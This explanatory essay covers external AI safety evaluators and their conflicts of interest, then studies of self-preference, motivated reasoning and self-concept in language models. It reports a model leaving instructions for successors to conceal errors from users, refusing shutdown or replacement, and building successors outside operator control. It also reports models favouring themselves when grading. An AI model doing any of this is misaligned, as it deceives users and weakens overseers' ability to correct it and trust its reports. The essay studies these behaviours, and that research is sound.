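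Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use and train them, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training has encouraged OpenAI's models to work secretly against their developers. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee OpenAI hasn't chosen approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

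These rules let OpenAI influence what evidence the evaluators see, even if they judge it fairly. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, but outsiders may find it hard to check whether a stated reason, such as security or intellectual property, is the real one. One important protection is that when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers will then know where evidence is missing, which they couldn't learn from the summary of the summer trial.

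Critics think that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. She values these interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. None of the four can read employees' Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly.

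OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organizations are good choices and is glad the work is happening, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. Mother Jones is harsher and argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators investigate. Some of these critics also have stakes. Korbak had just lost his job at OpenAI, and Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI.

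The other agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind and can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges the scope is narrower than METR proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Such help may benefit a company greatly, but the public learns less from it about whether the company's safety claims are true.

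Apollo thinks truly independent evaluation requires the access an employee has. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives one reason, from John Steidley of the research group Palisade. If a model lets people shut it down in a test, it may be safe, or its developers may have trained it to pass that test, and only someone who can see the training data can tell which. A company can also gain an unfair advantage by learning the test questions beforehand. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial arrangement in which Google could not see the evaluators' test prompts.

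### Who pays and who chooses

The experiment with role-assigned auditors suggests that evaluators may favor a company simply because they work for it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic considers this funding arrangement a response to urgency and thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, but it gives Accenture a reason to hope that AI is safe enough to sell.

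On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the leading AI companies and no payment that depended on their findings. A company can meet the second condition by paying the same fee whatever its evaluators find. But it can still decline to hire them again, so they may expect lenient findings to bring them more work.

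ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to work with evaluators besides Accenture, and that Accenture will work with other AI companies. If several evaluators examined the same company, a lenient one would be easier to spot, though the company would still have chosen all of them.

From January 2028, a new Illinois law will require companies that develop the most advanced AI and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of whether they comply with it, and to publish summaries. The companies would still choose their auditors if "commission" means what it does in ordinary auditing, where companies usually hire their own.

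### What insiders know better

Outsiders may be fairer than developers but less accurate, because they know less about the system. Apollo Research accepts that developers have far more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than outsiders can realistically build up. But it argues that outsiders can contribute specialist skills in detecting deception, which companies don't need for building products, and can use those skills at several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says outside assessments should complement internal ones, not replace them.

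The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a lack of time can limit outside researchers. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. An employee who had worked on the system for a year would have known where to look. An AI agent doesn't share an employee's hopes, but it may have its own biases when it judges other models.

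Insiders sometimes publish bad news about their own systems. OpenAI reported that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions to conceal errors from users. OpenAI also cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside assessors. But a company, like a person, can know that it is prone to bias and still miss that bias in a particular report.

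The violinist knew better than her friends how nervous she had been, but they were better placed to judge her playing. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may be the best source on which data went into a model or which alarms the team ignored, but may be worse placed to decide how many ignored alarms are too many. That question leaves more room for judgment, and she may be answerable for the result. An outsider can take the facts from her and apply a standard she didn't choose, provided he can check at least some of those facts himself.

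### The evaluators' own stakes

Evaluators have interests even when a company doesn't pay them. METR is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it must compete directly with AI companies for employees. Some of its staff may therefore see those companies as possible future employers.

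These interests and METR's need for access could make it too gentle, since a company can decline to invite it back. Other interests could make it too severe. METR's mission is to warn the world about dangerous AI, and its staff presumably joined because they consider the danger real. Donors have less reason to support it if the danger is small. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw also gets more attention than one who finds nothing, and a researcher who has publicly predicted a disaster may be embarrassed if the evidence is reassuring.

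METR's published findings are not consistently alarming. Its 2025 trial suggested that AI helped programmers less than almost everyone had thought, which made it seem less likely that AI would soon speed up its own development. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low, it criticized nearly every step but agreed with the conclusion. These are only a few cases, and METR chose which studies to run. They are still better evidence about its fairness than its funding is, because they show what it concluded when the evidence pointed away from danger.

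One possible remedy is to copy the therapy trials that supporters of both treatments supervise. Before the next staff survey, Anthropic and a critic who expects the model to be dangerous could agree on the questions and on how many high answers would count against the company's claim. They could also have an outsider follow up with every participant in the same way. Each side would still hope for its preferred result, but neither could reinterpret the answers afterwards without the other noticing.

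## Do AI systems favour themselves when they judge themselves?

A company can also use its own model as an evaluator. Developers now often use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by its model Claude. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

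Claude also helped to produce that figure. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how much AI had contributed to them, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude tends to overstate its own part, 26% is too high. That tendency probably wouldn't explain the whole rise if Claude rated the February tasks in the same way, because it would have inflated the earlier figure too. But it may have inflated the February figure less, because there may have been fewer borderline tasks then for Claude to overrate.

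### Telling a model what it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested whether models favour themselves even when they have no work to grade. They ran 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war". It had to write one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would put its own name with pleasant words, and its rival's with unpleasant ones, about half the time. When queried through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 87% to 98% of the words.

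When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through the programming interface (API), the preference vanished, and the figures fell to 51% and 53%. This is probably because the website starts each conversation with a hidden instruction telling the model that it is ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. Without that instruction, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it readily answered Claude 2.0.

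Lehr and colleagues could therefore add one line to the instructions that told a model either what it really was or that it was its rival, a manipulation no psychologist can perform on the violinist.

| Model and rival | Words that favored the model's real name when told the truth | When told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
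| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 90% | 12% |

In three of the four comparisons the preference reversed, and in the fourth it nearly disappeared. The models also came to favor the company that made whichever model they were supposed to be. The pattern held for "Kingo", a model the researchers had invented, so the preference can't depend only on what the models had already read about the names.

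Lehr and colleagues also report the results as Cohen's *d*, which here divides the average's distance from 50% by how much the answers varied. On the public websites *d* ranged from 1.1 to 5.2, where 0.8 counts as large, and it reached −37.5 when GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini. These figures are hard to compare with human ones, because a model gives almost the same answer every time, and dividing by a tiny variation produces a huge number. For example, GPT-4o's preference over Claude on the website (90%) had a *d* of 1.8, while Claude's preference over GPT (97%) had a *d* of 5.2. The percentages are a better guide to the size of the preference.

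A preference in a word game might not affect decisions, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on hiring a manager, buying security software and using a medical chatbot. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a chatbot built on GPT slightly safer than one built on Gemini (4.77 versus 4.61 on a 7-point scale). When told it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini chatbot safer (5.12 versus 4.57). Across these tests, the models significantly favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 cases. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point, but they could still decide a close choice between two products.

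Having just read a name doesn't seem to explain why the models favored it, because "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce a preference for ChatGPT, and often strengthened the preference for the other model. Lehr and colleagues also considered whether the models were only playing the part they had been given. When the models were told to be neutral and unbiased, their preference hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because a model that was playing a part could fail to stop when asked. Models often fail to follow such instructions, as in the self-blinding experiment described earlier.

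### Unfair preference and deserved credit

Grading is harder to study than the word task, in which no name deserves the pleasant words more than another. A model that prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. To account for this, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, show a model two unlabelled answers to the same question, one of which it wrote, and record how often it prefers its own. They then subtract how often a panel of three other models prefers that answer.

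Suppose two models each judge 100 pairs of answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers its own answer | 70 | 80 |
| Reference panel prefers that model's answer | 60 | 85 |
| Difference | +10 | −5 |

Model B chooses its own answers more often than Model A does, but those answers deserve to win even more often, so only Model A overrates itself. Chen and colleagues found a real case like Model B's. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. Small models judged themselves much less accurately. The gap between the model's rate and the panel's was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model they tested and 2.1 points for one 28 times as large.

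The subtraction is accurate only if the reference is. Chen and colleagues had people judge 100 of the pairs. The people preferred the larger of two Llama models in 63 cases and the panel preferred it in 66, but they agreed on only 74 pairs, so many individual disagreements canceled out in the totals. The panel's members may also share preferences with the model they are checking. *M-GATE* (2026), which compares each of three judges with the other two, acknowledges that its method would miss any bias common to all three. After allowing for quality, it found little self-preference, and most of that came from one judge, made by Google. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human judgments as well as control models, and still found that most of the judges it tested favored their own or a related model.

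A model can also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. In the 100 pairs above, Model A chose its own answer in 54 of the 60 pairs where it was better and 16 of the 40 where it was worse. The difference of 10 is the 16 worse answers of its own that it chose minus the 6 better ones it rejected. But a judge who didn't understand the questions would also get many of those 40 wrong, without favoring anyone.

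To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replace the model's own bad answer with an equally bad one by a different model and measure how often the judge chooses the substitute. If Model A chooses the substitute 14 times out of 40, only 2 of its 16 undeserved wins can be attributed to self-preference. Coutts used a similar control by having some participants judge another person's quiz score.

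Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answers 37.6% of the time, but only 4.9 percentage points more often than it chose other models' equally bad answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favored other models' wrong answers over its own. So some models do favor themselves when they grade, but much of what looked like self-preference was poor judgment about hard questions.

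Anthropic asked Claude how much of a project it had done, but none of these experiments tested how models answer that question. They make it reasonable to worry about Anthropic's index, but they don't show whether it is wrong or by how much.

### When the answer comes before the reasons

A model may also produce an argument for an answer that it reached in some other way. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint. The hint might be a remark that an expert favors answer B, a hidden label marking B as correct, or an earlier reply in which the model seems to have chosen B already. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Mirtaheri and Belkin sorted the results into three main groups:

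- *Motivated*: the model gives another answer without the hint, but B with it.
- *Aligned*: the model answers B either way.
- *Resistant*: the model gives another answer either way.

The models rarely switched to an answer the hint hadn't suggested, so the change in wording alone can't explain most of the switches. They switched more on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. Schwitzgebel and Ellis expect a similar pattern in people.

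A motivated answer and an aligned one can look the same, since both end in B and the reasoning may never mention the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained probes, which are small programs that predict something from the numbers inside a model as it works. When tested on cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint, a probe could partly predict whether the model would switch before it wrote any reasoning. Given one case where the model switched and one where it didn't, the probe scored the switch higher between 65% and 82% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

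These early probes distinguished motivated answers from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, another model that had read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano. In one test of a Qwen model, a probe could identify the hinted answer almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly better than chance in the middle, and almost perfectly again near the end.

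These results fit the idea that the model leans towards an answer first and then writes an argument for it, as the violinist did when she blamed the dry hall. But the probes may be detecting something that merely accompanies the switch, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether it helps to cause the switch. A hint is also different from a wish, and can even be evidence, since an expert's preference for B is a reason to choose B. In that case, the only fault may be that the written reasoning doesn't mention the expert.

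Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested for something closer to human motivated reasoning. They gave ten models the texts and questions from four studies of political opinion, which had involved 8,558 people in total. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position, but those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law did not.

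The models didn't reproduce these patterns. Pate and colleagues measured how closely each model's average answers matched people's across conditions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and found no strong match for any model in any study. GPT-4o mini scored 0.53 in the energy law study but −0.26 in a study of oil drilling and immigration. The models' opinions also matched their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's opinions matched theirs. Many models often declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers in all four studies.

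This failure doesn't show that the models were impartial. Most of the tests didn't assign them a party, so they may have had no side to favour. In one study, Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic details and still didn't find the human pattern, but they cite other research that found something like motivated reasoning in models assigned a political identity. Lehr and colleagues also found large effects only when a model had some indication of which side was its own.

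### Training a model to say what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, changed what kind of thing a model took itself to be, rather than the name it was given, as in those experiments. They trained five models to use "I" for one of five things: the file of numbers that defines the model (its weights), the program now running, the whole family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to and when it would cease to exist. They removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a desire or a value, or that claimed consciousness.

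They then described situations and had the models choose what should happen. In one, a maintainer proposed ending one of the five things and keeping the rest. In others, the model could accept replacement by an identical system, or approve a copy of itself that would bring no practical benefit. The table shows averages across the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Change in how often it refused to let that thing end, in percentage points | Said an identical system "is me" | Accepted replacement by an identical system | Approved a copy of itself |
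|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | (baseline) | Under 1% | 47% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 53% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 45% |
| Running program | +52 | 0% | 11% | 24% |

When asked whether an identical system "is me", the models mostly repeated what they had learned. Their refusals went beyond it, because the dialogues didn't include the idea that a model should protect what it is. Most versions became more willing to give up things they didn't identify with, so they weren't simply resisting all change. When they designed a successor, the untrained models left it under the operator's control 96% of the time. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so less than half the time, and mostly trained the successor as their own continuation.

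This doesn't show that a model really is its weights or its goal. Hao and Ho produced five incompatible accounts from the same starting models, and each version made choices that fitted its own account. The training would have had these effects whichever account was true, so the choices aren't evidence for any of them. Nor is the ease with which the goal version accepted replacement, just as Parfit's relief at his view of personal identity was no evidence for that view.

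The choices are also limited evidence of what a model would do, because Hao and Ho used hypothetical situations with fixed options, and no model could act on its answer. They state that their findings don't imply that the models have experiences, or a self beyond the descriptions they produce. Human writing often describes people trying to preserve whatever they consider themselves to be, and a model that learned from it might continue the pattern without wanting anything.

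### Whether "motivated" is the right word

Motivated reasoning in people involves a wish, but researchers who study models use the word "motivated" more loosely. Mirtaheri and Belkin call an answer motivated if a hint changed it. Lehr and colleagues use the term "self-love", but add that their results imply neither sentience nor agency. A self-favoring answer doesn't show that a model wished for that answer, took comfort in it or believed it. None of these experiments measured anything like relief, and a preference that reverses when one line of instructions gives the model a different identity doesn't look like a lasting wish.

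Several other causes could produce the same answers. For example, a model may rate text more highly because the text is familiar. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a new style, one Llama model's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among the texts most predictable to the judges, some self-preference remained on programming tasks and hardly any on medical questions. So familiarity may explain more of the effect in some subjects than in others.

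A model may also write in the style it rates highly. It would then prefer its own answers because they meet its standard, and would also prefer anyone else's answers that met it.

Self-preference might also come from training. Developers reward models for answers that raters like, which might teach a model to speak well of itself or of the company that made it. These rewards can't be the only cause, because Chen and colleagues found self-preference in models that had not yet received this training. An early version of Llama 3.1 8B favored itself by 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 points for the version with the later training.

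To correct a model's grading, a developer needs to know which of these causes is responsible, but not whether the model has wishes. Removing names helps if the model is responding to a name. If it recognizes a style instead, rewriting the answers may help, but neither change helps a model that can't understand the questions. For its automation index, Anthropic could have staff and another company's model rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and publish how their ratings differ from Claude's.
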